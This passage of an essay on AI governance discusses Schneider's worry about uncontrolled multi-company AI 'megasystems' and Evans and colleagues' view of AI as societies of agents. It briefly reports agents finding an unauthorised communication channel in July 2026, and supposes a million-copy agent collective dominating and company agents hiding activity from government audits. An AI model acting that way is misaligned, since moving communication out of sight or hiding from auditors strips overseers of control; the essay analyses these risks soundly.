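Somebody has to be able to set those rules. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Susan Schneider (2024) worries that AI services from competing companies could combine into a "megasystem" that nobody designed or has the authority to control. She compares a company carefully testing its own chatbot to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

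She adds that people may be unable to tell where such a system begins and ends. One app can belong to several networks, each of which does something different with the same data, and some participants may be hidden. A regulator who wanted to shut down a harmful system would first have to identify its parts.

Schneider cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. This is weak evidence that AI systems can organise themselves in ways their developers didn't intend, because the game rewarded the teams for winning. The agents that found an unauthorised channel in July 2026 are much better evidence. But those agents were all in one company's tests, and Schneider is concerned with systems that no single company can inspect.

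Schneider thinks a megasystem might develop goals of its own, but it could be dangerous without them. A group of competing services with no way of reaching joint judgments would be more like the bond market than a company, and markets can do a lot of damage without having goals.

### Could one system still dominate?

Evans and colleagues say that fear of a single superintelligence leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. Their evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. If arguing with itself makes one model better at reasoning, a single system can have some of the advantages of a group. Han found that the strongest model tested didn't need the rules that helped weaker ones, so any advantage groups have today may not last.

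A society of agents can also act as a single agent. Evans and colleagues note that companies and states act in ways that no individual member fully controls. A group of a million copies of one model, working for one company towards one goal, would be a society by their description, but to everyone else it would look like a single, very powerful competitor. If it got far enough ahead of the others, most of the reasons for fearing a dominant AI would apply to it.

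Advanced AI that worked like an institution would also be hard for other institutions to check. The American founders, whom Evans and colleagues cite, wanted each branch of government to be strong enough to resist the others. If a company's AI agents were much more capable than the labour department's, the department's audits might miss much of what those agents tried to hide.
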